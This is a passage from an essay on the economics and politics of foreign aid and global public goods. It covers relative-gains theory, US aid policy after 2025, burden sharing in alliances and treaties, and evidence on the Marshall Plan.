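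As a simplified example of the effect, suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of all other states. It can make a deal that brings it 10 and its partner 30, while states outside the deal gain nothing.

| Number of states | Average gain of the others | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 10 − 20k |
| 3 | 15 | 10 − 5k |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 + 2.5k |

A k of 1 is enough to rule the deal out when there are only two states, but when there are five, the state should sign whatever its k because it gains more than its average competitor.

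This result depends on which states the state compares itself with. If there are five states but it puts 90% of the weight on its partner, the value of the deal is 10 − 17k, almost as low as with two states. In a published exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not need them. Mosher (2003) later argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the result rests on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions.

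Public goods pose a more serious problem, because no state is left out of the benefits. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Snidal's conclusion is wrong for public goods with many states. The claim comes from the applicant's own master's dissertation, but simple arithmetic supports a version of it. The state with busy airports pays 3 for a surveillance system worth 4 to itself and 2 to every other state, so it gains 1 while each of the others gains 2. Adding more states doesn't close that gap, so the project is worth 1 − k whether there are two states or two hundred. A state that pays alone for a global public good can therefore fall behind all the others at once, and having other states share the cost would help it more than adding states that benefit without paying.

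### When an advantage becomes a weapon

A state might care about the gap between itself and a rival because it likes being ahead, or because being behind is dangerous. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that the concern comes from the constraints states face. Economists likewise assume that a monopolist and a small shopkeeper both want to maximise profit, and explain their different behaviour by the different markets they face.

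In Powell's model, a state's advantage matters only if the state can turn it into force. Suppose two equally strong states each hold territory worth 100, and the winner of a war would take everything. An attack has an even chance of success, so on average it gains nothing, and the cost of fighting makes it a net loss. Now suppose a deal gives A 10 and B 12, and B spends its extra wealth on weapons that raise its chance of winning to 55%. B would now gain 10 on average by attacking, before the cost of fighting.

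If each side would lose 30 from the fighting itself, B does not attack and A keeps its gain of 10. If each would lose only 5, B attacks. A then expects to lose 10 in territory and another 5 from the fighting, which is more than it gained from the deal, so it should have refused. Neither state wants to be ahead for its own sake. A refuses only because B would lose little enough from fighting to use its advantage.

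A military advantage can be useful without a war, however. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) modelled two states whose weapons also influence how they settle their disputes. A state with stronger forces might get a better deal on a border or a shipping lane. Fearon also showed why refusing to cooperate is costly for both sides. Buying weapons to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for them, which gives its neighbour reason to arm as well.

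For two leading powers such as the United States and China, Powell's condition matters more than Snidal's. Each measures itself mainly against the other, so neither is much reassured by the existence of nearly two hundred other states. Snidal accepted that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate. How Powell's condition applies depends on the good. Because nuclear weapons make an all-out war ruinous, neither country has much reason to fear the other getting slightly richer from trade in furniture, but each has more reason to fear the other getting a better missile guidance system. The United States and the Soviet Union could both support the eradication of smallpox during the Cold War because neither could use the absence of smallpox against the other.

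A government that wants to apply the realist objection should therefore set k separately for each project, based on how easily and quickly a rival could turn the benefit into military or bargaining power. For AI safety research, that depends on whether shared findings would also help a rival build more powerful systems.

### Something definite for the payer

In May 2017, H. R. McMaster, then US national security adviser, and Gary Cohn, the president's chief economic adviser, defended Donald Trump's first foreign trip in the *Wall Street Journal*. Their article, *America First Doesn't Mean America Alone*, said that the world is "not a 'global community' but an arena" in which nations, businesses and others compete for advantage. Critics took this to mean that America loses whenever another country gains.

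McMaster and Cohn wrote that the United States would work with others where interests aligned, and that Trump had reaffirmed its commitment to NATO while pressing allies to bear a fairer share of the cost. Competitors can have interests in common, as two rival shops both benefit from a lit street. McMaster and Cohn reject paying for such shared benefits on behalf of a community that may not exist, without asking what other countries will contribute.

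The second Trump administration applied this attitude to aid. An executive order of 20 January 2025, *Reevaluating and Realigning United States Foreign Aid*, described the aid bureaucracy as "not aligned with American interests and in many cases antithetical to American values". It paused development assistance for 90 days while officials reviewed each programme. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, then said every dollar must be justified by whether it makes America safer, stronger or more prosperous.

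"Safer" is the same standard that Marshall and Mattis used. Supporters of the new doctrine differ mainly in how much evidence they demand and in their suspicion of benefits that are hard to trace. When nobody can check an official's estimate of the risk avoided, taxpayers have good reason to ask for benefits they can see.

In a July 2025 State Department statement, *Making Foreign Aid Great Again*, Rubio wrote that countries in sub-Saharan Africa had received $165 billion since 1991, yet voted with the United States on only 29% of essential United Nations resolutions in 2023. This is fair criticism of anyone who promised that aid would buy loyalty. But a country's voting record is weak evidence of whether aid to it makes Americans safer, because a government can vote against the United States while its laboratories detect an epidemic before it reaches American soil. The figure also doesn't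 show how those countries would have voted without the money.

The administration has continued to fund some shared goods on stricter terms. Its *America First Global Health Strategy* (September 2025) set a goal of detecting outbreaks within seven days and called for agreements that shift more of the cost to recipients. Under the agreement with Kenya that December, the United States planned to provide up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya pledged to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Truman's aid programme likewise required allies to contribute to the common defence.

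A rule that spending must buy something definite favours goods that one country can own. A donor can contract for a military base or a supply of minerals and stop paying if the other side fails to deliver. No contract can give a donor sole ownership of a public good, so a strict version of the rule would exclude some of the most valuable projects along with the worthless ones.

The administration's *National Security Strategy* (November 2025) went further, rejecting the idea of the United States "propping up the entire world order like Atlas". Kindleberger thought that somebody had to do this job. The administration complains that other rich countries left the job to the United States, and they did free ride on some of what it paid for. If the United States pays less, they may pay more, or they may leave the job undone, as countries did in 1931.

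### Aid and bad government

The economist William Easterly, who spent many years at the World Bank, criticizes aid for failing the people it is supposed to help. In *The White Man's Burden* (2006), he noted that the West had spent $2.3 trillion on aid over five decades and still had not got twelve-cent malaria medicines to all the children who needed them. He blamed a lack of feedback, because villagers who receive a useless well can't take their business elsewhere, as a shop's customers can, or vote out the donor.

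Aid can also weaken the link between a government and its citizens. A ruler who depends on foreign money instead of taxes has to satisfy donors rather than taxpayers. The economist Angus Deaton made a similar argument in *The Great Escape* (2013). In a particularly bad case, Human Rights Watch's *Development without Freedom* (2010) found that local officials in Ethiopia had used donor-supported programmes to reward supporters of the ruling party and punish opponents.

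Studies of many countries disagree about how common this is. *The Curse of Aid* (2008), by Simeon Djankov, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol, covered 108 recipient countries between 1960 and 1999. It estimated that five years of aid at the 75th percentile of the sample lowered a country's score on a ten-point democracy index by between half a point and almost a full point. *Does Foreign Aid Harm Political Institutions?* (2016), by Sam Jones and Finn Tarp, used later data and found a small positive effect overall, mostly from steady funding for better government. Cause and effect are hard to separate because badly governed countries tend to be poor and poor countries attract aid.

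The main reply to Easterly is that aid's effect depends on who gives the money and why. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Thad Dunning, 2004) found that aid to sub-Saharan Africa was associated with slightly more democracy only after the Cold War. During the Cold War, a donor that threatened to cut off a dictator risked losing him to the other side. Donors can also pay for vaccines or send money through charities, which gives a ruler less to hand out to his friends. Easterly himself favoured narrow projects whose results independent evaluators could check.

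American policy since 2025 does not fit this reply well. Rubio criticised the large network of charities and contractors that delivered US aid, and the new health agreements give recipient governments a bigger role. That may cut overheads and encourage governments to take responsibility for their own clinics, but it also sends more of the money through the officials Easterly trusts least.

### What the disagreement depends on

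Someone who regards aid as an investment can accept Grieco's formula and much of Easterly's criticism and still support a particular project. Suppose the state with busy airports pays 3 for a laboratory abroad, which the host country promises to keep running. The laboratory is worth 4 to the donor and 2 to the donor's main rival if the host keeps its promise, and nothing to either if the host lets it decay. Let *r* be the chance that the host keeps its promise. The table gives the project's value to the donor.

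| Chance that the host keeps its promise | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 70% | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

A supporter and a sceptic may agree completely about what the laboratory does but disagree about whether funding it is a gain or a loss. The supporter, who trusts the host and ignores the rival, calculates a gain of 1, while the sceptic, who gives the host a 70% chance and sets k at 1, calculates a loss of 1.8.

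The value of k should depend on whether the rival can turn its benefit into power. The rival could gain very little power from an earlier warning of influenza, so a k of 1 would be hard to defend for this project. For a laboratory that also taught the rival how to make dangerous viruses, even a k of 1 might be too low.

A donor can judge *r* by whether the host pays its share of the salaries and reports outbreaks promptly. It can also release the money in stages, so that it loses less if the host breaks its promise. The threat to stop paying is weaker if the host can turn to the donor's rival for money, as many governments did during the Cold War. Competition between donors can therefore raise *k* while lowering *r*.

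## The case for funding shared goods by rule, and the case for funding by need

Both sides of that argument judge a project by what one donor gets out of it. When a project benefits many countries, many economists would instead start by adding up what it is worth to all of them and comparing the total with the cost. Only then would they argue about who pays. On this view, a contribution to a shared good is a purchase rather than charity, like a household's share of the bill for repairing the roof of a block of flats.

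People who think aid should be based on need object instead that security programmes and shared goods both draw on the limited budget for helping the poorest.

### Adding up the benefits

Paul Samuelson's condition gives the right amount of a public good to buy. Countries should keep adding to it until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to country 1, and so on for each of the *n* countries, and MC is what that unit costs. All the benefits count because every country uses the same unit. Samuelson traced the theory behind his 1954 paper to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

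Suppose a laboratory that identifies new diseases costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of ten countries. No country will buy it alone, because that would mean spending 100 to get 30. The total benefit to all ten is 300, and if they split the bill equally, each pays 10 and comes out 20 ahead.

If a second laboratory would be worth 20 to each of the ten countries, a third 10 and a fourth 5, the combined benefits are 200, 100 and 50. The countries should build three laboratories, since the third only just covers its cost and the fourth would not. If each country decided alone, they would build none, because a laboratory would cost more than it was worth to any one of them.

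Now suppose that some countries refuse to pay for the first laboratory and the others cover the whole bill.

| Countries that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each country that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 | n/a |
| 9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 30.0 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 30.0 |

A country that defects alone gains 30 instead of 20, and costs each of the others only about 1. The project can survive six refusals. Once only four countries are paying, one more departure would end it, because the remaining three would each have to pay 33.3 for something worth 30.

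In a paper in *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), a volume from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, the economist Scott Barrett wrote that countries could probably supply a one-off good whose cost exceeds any one country's benefit but not the total, provided they coordinated their contributions. His examples include CERN, the European physics laboratory that governments founded by treaty in 1953. Goods that countries can supply in any amount, such as cuts in pollution, are harder to supply, because a government can do slightly less than its share without making the whole effort fail.

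Equal shares also deal with part of the realist objection. If all ten countries pay, each gains 20 and none moves ahead of the others, so it makes no difference how much weight a government puts on its rival's gains. But a country that refuses while the others pay finishes 11.1 ahead of each of them.

Real countries don't benefit equally. Charging each in proportion to its benefit, which might seem fair, would give every government a reason to understate that benefit. A country that gains 30 but claims to gain 10 would cut its bill from 10 to about 3.6. Partly for this reason, international bodies usually base their charges on national income, which is harder to understate.

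### How each country's effort adds up

The example assumes that it doesn't matter which country the money comes from or where it goes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total supply of a shared good can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest. If three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the results are as follows.

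| Type of good | Amount supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summation (the total counts) | 16 | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest-link (the smallest effort counts) | 2 | Eradicating a disease |
| Best-shot (the largest effort counts) | 9 | Inventing a vaccine |

For a summation good, an extra unit of effort helps equally wherever it happens, so it should happen where it is cheapest, whoever pays. The main problem is free riding, which can get worse as some countries do more. Barrett notes that countries which cut pollution raise their industries' costs, so some dirty production moves abroad and increases emissions there. This calls for an agreement that sets each country's share and covers most of the large producers.

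For a weakest-link good such as smallpox eradication, extra effort helps only in the country doing least. As long as smallpox survived in one country, it could return to any other, and spending more in countries already free of it would not have eradicated it. Rich countries therefore need to spend money in the places furthest behind, and equal national budgets would be a mistake.

For a best-shot good, only the leading effort matters. If ten governments each spend a tenth of the cost of a vaccine programme in their own laboratories, they may get nothing, while the same money in one capable laboratory could succeed. They should pool it and agree beforehand who may use the result. Sometimes a single country has enough reason to go ahead alone, as Barrett thinks the United States had with polio vaccines. An American charity paid for the research behind the two polio vaccines, which the whole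 world went on to use.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how these differences affect free riding. In theory, people free ride least on weakest-link goods, because anyone who holds back reduces their own benefit, and most on best-shot goods, because only the largest contribution counts. The experiments strongly supported this prediction. But a government may fail to do its part because it has no money, and better incentives won't solve that problem.

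### Why large allies pay more

Americans were complaining about their allies' low defence spending long before Donald Trump did. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that this low spending was a predictable result of national interest rather than a moral failing.

Their argument works for any two allies of different sizes. Suppose each unit of defence costs 10 and protects both.

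| Unit of defence | Worth to the large ally | Worth to the small ally | Combined worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 2nd | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 3rd | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 4th | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 5th | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Alone, the large country would buy three units of defence and the small one would buy one. Once they are allies, the large country still buys three, but the small country buys none, because a fourth unit would cost 10 and be worth only 4 to it. The small country therefore gets a third of the benefit and pays none of the cost. The alliance also has too little defence, since the fourth unit would be worth 12 to the two countries together, but neither will buy it.

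Reality is less extreme, mainly because a country that gets free protection is in effect richer and may spend some of the gain on defence. But the pattern did appear in NATO. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly.

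For comparison, Olson and Zeckhauser looked at a different NATO budget, which covered common pipelines and supply depots. Members funded it by negotiated percentages, so each paid part of the cost of every addition. On their figures for 1960, the United States paid 37% of these costs, although its military budget was about 74% of the members' combined military budgets. Smaller economies tended to pay more for the depots relative to their income than larger ones did.

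The cost-sharing rule changes how much each ally wants to buy. In the example, suppose the large country pays two thirds of the cost of every unit and the small one pays a third. A fourth unit costs the large country 6.7 and is worth 8 to it, and costs the small country 3.3 and is worth 4 to it. Both want the fourth unit but not a fifth, so they agree on four, which is the amount given by Samuelson's condition.

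The comparison isn't a clean test. The depots stood in continental Europe, host countries eventually owned them, and building them brought in foreign currency. Other members also had their own reasons to spend. Looking back on the paper, Zeckhauser noted that Portugal spent 7.7% of its national product on defence because it was fighting to keep its colonies. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, a critique published more than twenty years after the paper, argued that it was still very much in doubt what it meant to call America's allies free riders.

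Their evidence on foreign aid was weaker. In 1960 donors with larger economies gave a clearly larger share of their income, but in 1962 the relationship was weaker and could have been due to chance. The economists suspected that many donors were paying for a private benefit, such as influence in a former colony. They concluded that lecturing small countries about fairness would be divisive and ineffective, and that governments should instead change the rules for sharing costs.

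### Rules that change the incentive

Assessed contributions are the closest thing states have to a tax. Members of an organisation agree on a formula, and each owes its share. In UN peacekeeping, the five permanent members of the Security Council pay about 22% more than their share of the ordinary UN budget, in return for a veto over which missions go ahead. Poorer countries pay less. A state that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly, and in May 1999, 30 states were without a vote for this reason.

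This penalty doesn't deter every member. The United States withheld money until other members agreed to cut its share of the ordinary budget from 25% to 22%. Still, assessments usually bring in money more reliably than appeals do. When the World Health Organization was eradicating smallpox, voluntary contributions were small and slow to arrive, even near the end. Barrett adds that a government may hold back out of fear as well as greed, because it will lose its money if too few others pay. An assessment that binds every government removes much of that fear.

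Under matching, one country's payment triggers payments by others. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a version from the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested fixing each ally's percentage of the total and leaving the total open. In the ten-country example, each 1 spent on the laboratory brings a country only 0.3 in benefits. If the other nine match its payment of 1, the laboratory receives 10 and the country gets 3 in benefits. But a government could announce money it had already planned to spend and claim the match anyway.

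A minimum participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the laboratory agreement requires all ten, a country that refuses gives up a gain of 20 instead of getting an extra 10. But the other nine would each gain 18.9 by going ahead without it, so they will be tempted to drop the clause, and the country that refused may expect them to. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases even after the United States declined to ratify it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had joined. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a stronger reason to join.

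Some countries gain so little from an agreement that they won't join if it costs them anything. The remedy is for the other members to pay their incremental cost, which is what supplying the shared good adds to their spending. If a poor country's usual refrigerant costs it $4 and one that spares the ozone layer costs $10, the others pay it $6. The country is then no worse off for joining, and the payers get a good they could not have had without that country.

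Glennie's *The birth of global public investment* (2025) proposes extending shared contributions to international public finance in general, so that countries fund shared goods and development collectively and decide together how to spend the money. A critique on the Devpolicy Blog (2023), run by Australia's Development Policy Centre, objects on practical grounds that setting up just one new system of burden sharing, for international climate finance, proved "difficult and messy". Doing the same for all global public goods at once would be much harder. NATO's depots and CERN suggest starting with one good and a limited group of payers.

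### Money where need is greatest

None of these rules makes poverty a reason for a country to receive anything. Samuelson's condition can even put poor countries at a disadvantage, since it measures benefits by what each country would pay.

Suppose one disease kills as many people in each of ten poor countries as another does in each of ten rich ones. Each rich government would pay 30 for a vaccine, while each poor government, with a thirtieth of the income, might pay 1. If each vaccine costs 100, the rich countries' vaccine passes a cost-benefit test because they would pay 300 in total. The poor countries' vaccine would save just as many lives but fails, because they would pay only 10. Medical research has followed a similar pattern. A paper that Barrett cites found that in 2000 only 10% of the world's research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people.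 Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to benefits for poor people, but for a rich government, accepting those weights means accepting that need matters.

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for a duty to help people in need, however far away, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, because we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He saw no moral reason why the child's distance from us should matter.

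Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, a dollar does as much good for someone living on $700 a year as $50 does for someone living on $35,000. Even if waste and corruption took four fifths of the money, the rest would do ten times as much good as the full amount would have done at home. By the same reasoning, aid does more good in a very poor country than in a middle-income one that is strategically useful.

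Thomas Pogge based his case on justice. He argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries help to keep poor ones poor, for example by letting any ruler who seizes power sell the country's oil and borrow in its name. If that is right, aid is compensation for harm, and donors should not ask what they will get back. Thomas Nagel replied in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that the full demands of justice apply only among people who live under the same state. But he accepted a duty to relieve extreme need abroad, so a government that followed him could spend less than Singer wants, though it would still have to send the money to the poorest.

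People who want to keep aid away from shared goods cannot always rely on Singer's principle. If a dollar spent on a shared good such as vaccine research would save more poor people than a dollar spent on rural clinics, the principle favours the research. Someone who cares only about need should therefore support funding shared goods unless the money would help poor people more elsewhere.

### Should shared goods count as aid?

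In 1999 the economist Inge Kaul published *Global Public Goods*, co-edited with Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern, which brought the term into aid policy. Donors soon began to describe some of their aid as spending on such goods. According to the Devpolicy Blog's *Public enemies* (2017), Kaul never wanted this and thought governments should finance global public goods separately from official development assistance (ODA).

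Separate budgets would make it clear what each payment is for. Anand (2002), in *Financing the Provision of Global Public Goods*, likewise argued against using ODA for these goods, and examined whether doing so skewed aid towards some recipients and crowded out ordinary development work. In the refrigerant example, a country that receives 6 to cover 6 in extra costs is no richer than before. If the donor counts the 6 as aid and cuts a school programme there to fund it, the donor's aid total stays the same, and the poor country bears the cost of protecting the ozone layer by losing school funding.

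Donors also have a target to meet. Rich countries promised in 1970 to give 0.7% of national income as ODA, but they gave 0.33% in 2021, according to D+C, a magazine on development policy. If more kinds of spending count as ODA, a government can get closer to the target without giving more to poor countries.

How much aid has shifted towards global public goods depends on what counts as one. Elgar (2023), in *Where global public goods meet development aid*, reported OECD estimates that spending on such goods rose from 37% of donors' bilateral aid in 2007–11 to around 60% in 2017–21. This broad estimate includes the cost of housing refugees in donor countries, which is hardly a global public good. Norway studied its own aid for 2015–20 in more detail and put the share at about 20%, according to *Building Financing Models to Support Global Public Goods at Scale* (2026), a policy brief from Club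 de Madrid, a forum of former heads of government. Elgar also found that aid for countries' own development priorities had fallen to less than half of the total, which is harder to explain away.

Elgar didn't want to tighten the definition of ODA. She argued that it should not matter if donors also benefit, as long as developing countries are the main beneficiaries, and that donors should provide more money for everything ODA covers. Davies (2015), in *Aiding Global Public Policy*, had already described the problem that arises without more money. Donors kept saying that aid was for the poorest countries' own needs while pressure grew to spend it on global challenges, and there was not enough aid for both.

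The cuts of 2025 have made this worse. Suppose a donor gives 100 in aid, 40 for shared goods and 60 for poor countries' own needs. If it cuts the total by 23%, roughly the fall in ODA that year, and protects the shared goods, the money for poor countries' needs drops from 60 to 37, a cut of 38%. Club de Madrid therefore insists that money for global public goods come on top of existing aid. But that requirement is hard to enforce, because nobody can observe what a government would have given otherwise.

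Kenny (2020), in *Official Development Assistance, Global Public Goods, and Implications for Climate Finance*, separates three questions that people tend to treat as one: whether spending counts as official development assistance (ODA), whether it pays for a global public good, and whether it uses money efficiently. Research on a Covid-19 vaccine could be an excellent use of money and still not count as ODA if the donor's main aim was to protect its own citizens.

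Climate spending may be inefficient. In *Does Mitigation ODA Reduce Emissions?* (2024), Kenny estimated that donors devoted about $30 billion of aid to cutting emissions in 2020. This was too little to slow climate change much, and he found disappointing evidence on how much carbon dioxide was avoided per dollar. If he is right, poor countries lost development money with little benefit to the world.

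If shared goods no longer counted as ODA, a finance minister might cancel the spending because it would no longer help to meet an aid target. Kaul's separation of shared goods from aid works only if another ministry, such as health or defence, pays for what the country's own citizens receive.

### Goods that only poor countries can supply

For some shared goods, no clean separation is possible. A disease has to be eradicated in the poorest country as well as the richest. Suppose eradication is worth 30 to each of ten countries and requires each to spend 10 at home, but the poorest can afford only 4. If the other nine make up the missing 6, each pays about 0.7 more and still comes out more than 19 ahead. If they refuse because the money isn't for their own citizens, none of the ten gets the benefit. The payment also rids the poor country's people of the disease, so there is a stronger case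 for counting it as aid than for counting the refrigerant payment.

Pierre Jacquet and Sarah Marniesse, economists who also wrote for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, concluded that development and the supply of global public goods are often the same process, and called for more funding for these goods, including aid. In another paper for the task force, Heather Baser found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations over such goods or to carry out the resulting agreements. For example, a disease treaty that relies on working laboratories will fail in countries that have none.

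It can also be impossible to say which part of the spending is aid. For every $10 a rural clinic spends on treating patients, it might spend another $2 on collecting samples and reporting unusual illnesses. Other countries have a good reason to pay for the reporting. But if the government can't afford the clinic, they must pay for all of it or get no reports, and most of their money will go to ordinary health care for poor people.

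This reply covers only the needs that overlap with other countries' interests. A clinic near a forest where new viruses emerge may attract foreign money when a poorer district with more dying children does not. Poor countries may also rank the shared goods differently. A summary of Kaul's interview on the podcast Devpolicy Talks gives the example of an Ethiopian woman who knows that climate change matters but more urgently needs medicines to help her survive childbirth. Kaul proposes negotiating until every country is better off for taking part. In the eradication example, the nine richer countries need to pay only 6 to get the poorest one to join, but together they stand to gain 180, so the poorest country could reasonably ask for some of that gain to go to its maternity wards.

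## What the Marshall Plan achieved and by what means

Under the Marshall Plan, the United States paid, the recipients had to agree among themselves how to divide the money, and each accepted conditions on its own economic policy. Western Europe then grew faster than it ever had. Economists and historians still disagree about how much of that growth the aid caused.

### How the aid worked

The United States transferred about $13 billion to Western Europe between 1948 and 1951, though published totals differ slightly. Eichengreen and Uzan's *The Marshall Plan* (1992) reports that the Truman administration requested $14.2 billion, Congress authorised $13.4 billion, and $12.5 billion eventually became available. Crafts's survey of the economic research, also titled *The Marshall Plan* (2011), puts the cost at a little over 1% of American national product a year. That is about four times the share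 of income that donors gave as aid in 2025. The aid averaged about 2% of recipients' GDP a year, but the share varied widely.

| Recipient | Aid, 1948–51 ($ million) | Yearly share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,826 | 1.8 |
| France | 2,445 | 2.2 |
| Italy | 1,316 | 2.3 |
| West Germany | 1,297 | 1.5 |
| Netherlands | 877 | 4.0 |
| Austria | 561 | 5.7 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 547 | 2.2 |
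| Sweden | 119 | 0.4 |

Each country's share of Marshall Plan aid depended less on its general need than on its dollar deficit, the gap between what it needed to buy with dollars and the dollars it could earn. Britain received the most, although in 1947 its industrial output was already 10% above its pre-war level, while West Germany's was about a third of its pre-war level.

Most of the aid was a gift. Congress allowed loans but capped them at $1 billion in the first year. Very little of the aid arrived as cash, because Europe was mainly short of dollars, not of money in general. Eichengreen and Uzan repeat the story of a bicycle firm that nearly closed because it couldn't get $1,200 worth of American ball bearings. It had enough of its own currency, but the sellers wanted dollars.

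If a French mill needed American cotton, it paid in francs and the US government paid the supplier in dollars. Half of the first year's aid went on food, and over the whole programme only 12% went on machinery and vehicles. US farmers and exporters liked this arrangement, and a rule that American ships should carry the goods won over the unions. Many of the plan's supporters in Congress could therefore point to a specific benefit to their own voters.

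The French government then had to deposit francs equal to the value of the cotton in a special account, called a counterpart fund, and could spend them only with American approval. This gave the United States a say over two dollars' worth of spending for every dollar of aid, though the francs did not make France any richer, since they were already in the country. France, Italy and West Germany used about three quarters of these funds for production, such as power stations, railways and mines. Britain used 97% of its funds to pay off government debt.

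### Dividing the money and reviving trade

The State Department set the first allocations itself. It then told the Europeans to divide the aid through a new joint body, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which later became the OECD. In 1948 the members requested more than the $4.9 billion that Congress was willing to provide, so they had to cut one another's claims. All except Greece and Turkey accepted the result.

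The next year, the OEEC asked for $4.4 billion but Congress appropriated $3.7 billion, so a committee had to divide the shortfall among countries. Germany and Belgium took disproportionately large cuts. The talks were so difficult that governments decided to keep the same proportions for the third year. Even so, the Congressional Research Service reports that historians credit this bargaining with teaching European governments to cooperate, and link it to the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952.

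A different problem limited trade within Europe. Governments restricted currency exchange, so each pair of countries had to keep its trade roughly in balance. Suppose France wants 100 of goods from Belgium, Belgium wants 100 from Italy, and Italy wants 100 from France, with no demand in the opposite direction. Each country's total trade would balance, but if every pair has to balance separately, none of this trade can happen. If a clearing house adds up all the debts instead, they cancel out, and the full 300 of trade can go ahead.

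The European Payments Union did this from 1950. It also lent to members in temporary deficit, and the United States backed it with $350 million of Marshall aid. Members had to lower trade barriers and treat West German goods as favourably as anyone else's. The union was a club good, since it could keep out any government that refused these rules. When the union closed in 1958, trade among European countries was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Crafts cites a statistical study that attributes a good part of this growth to the union, after allowing for the size of the economies and the distance between them.

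### Was Europe recovering anyway?

The historian Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984) that recovery was well under way before the aid arrived, and that its pace would not have been very different without the plan. Production figures support his argument. Europe's industrial output rose by 15% between 1946 and 1947, 16% the following year and 14% the year after that, with no clear change when the Marshall Plan began. West Germany grew fastest, although its aid was small relative to its economy.

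The United States was already aiding Europe's recovery before the Marshall Plan. It gave about $13 billion between July 1945 and the end of 1947, nearly as much as in the four years of the plan. Steady growth could therefore mean that both rounds of aid mattered or that neither did. The main change in 1948 was that governments could plan on the money, because the new programme was a commitment for several years. Earlier relief might have stopped at any time, as De Long and Eichengreen (1991) point out in *The Marshall Plan*.

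Still, simple arithmetic suggests that Milward was right about investment. Crafts starts with aid worth 2% of GDP and assumes that recipients invested all of it. If a country's capital stock (its machines, buildings and roads) is worth twice its annual GDP, the aid makes that stock grow by an extra 1% a year. Economists usually assume that 1% more capital produces about 0.35% more output. The aid would then have raised growth by at most

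0.35 × (2 ÷ 2) = 0.35 percentage points a year.

Statistical estimates are close to this. Eichengreen and Uzan compared countries that received different amounts and found that aid worth 2% of national product raised investment by about 0.7% of national product in the following year, and growth by about 0.3 percentage points. De Long and Eichengreen used an early version of these results to calculate that the extra investment raised incomes after 1951 by about 2%. But industrial output in the participating countries rose by 55% between 1947 and 1951, so investment paid for by the aid can't explain much of the boom.

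They also tested whether American goods had relieved critical shortages. The most serious shortage was of coal, and Western Europe bought about 7% of its coal from the United States. If half the economy depended on coal and could not use other fuels, losing that 7% would have cut total output by a little over 3%. A more detailed calculation for Italy, which traced how a coal shortage would spread through steel and transport, gave a loss of 3.2% of one year's output. Both figures are deliberately too high, since firms would have found some substitutes and governments could have spent scarce dollars on coal instead of consumer goods.

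### Getting goods back to market

Eichengreen and Uzan then found that these channels did not fully explain why countries that received more aid grew faster. The link remained after they allowed for investment, trade deficits and public spending. Austria received aid worth 7% of its national product in 1948 and grew by an estimated extra 7 percentage points the following year.

They attributed this to the breakdown in trade between farms and cities that Marshall had described at Harvard. Governments held prices down while printing money to cover their deficits, and farmers who expected prices to jump held back their produce. By early 1947 much of Europe had as many cattle as before the war but far less meat in the shops. Everybody knew the remedy was to free prices and balance budgets. But somebody had to accept higher taxes, lower wages or smaller subsidies, and each group hoped another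 would give in first.

Aid made it less painful for groups competing over national income to concede. If their combined claims exceeded what the economy produced by 5%, aid worth 2.5% of national income halved the sacrifice they had to share. If the excess was 7.5%, the same aid cut the sacrifice by a third. A fairly small sum could plausibly have had a large effect this way, particularly in France and Italy, where the left and right were deadlocked.

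The evidence that Marshall aid had a large effect on growth is weaker than the story suggests. The comparison covers few countries, and a simple plot of growth against aid shows no clear relationship. The economists estimated the large effect by subtracting the effects they could measure, so it may include any other differences between the big recipients and the rest. In quarterly figures for ten countries from 1948 to 1955, aid first raised industrial production and then lowered it by about as much, which suggests that the plan brought recovery forward without permanently raising output.

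### Did the conditions do the work?

De Long and Eichengreen thought the plan's lasting benefit came from conditionality, the policies a government had to adopt to get the money. Each recipient signed a treaty with the United States promising to balance its budget, stabilise its currency and open its trade. They called the plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, a term for lending in return for market reforms. Without the plan, they suggested, Europe might have kept its wartime controls and ended up like Argentina, which was as rich as much of Western Europe in 1950 but far behind it a generation later.

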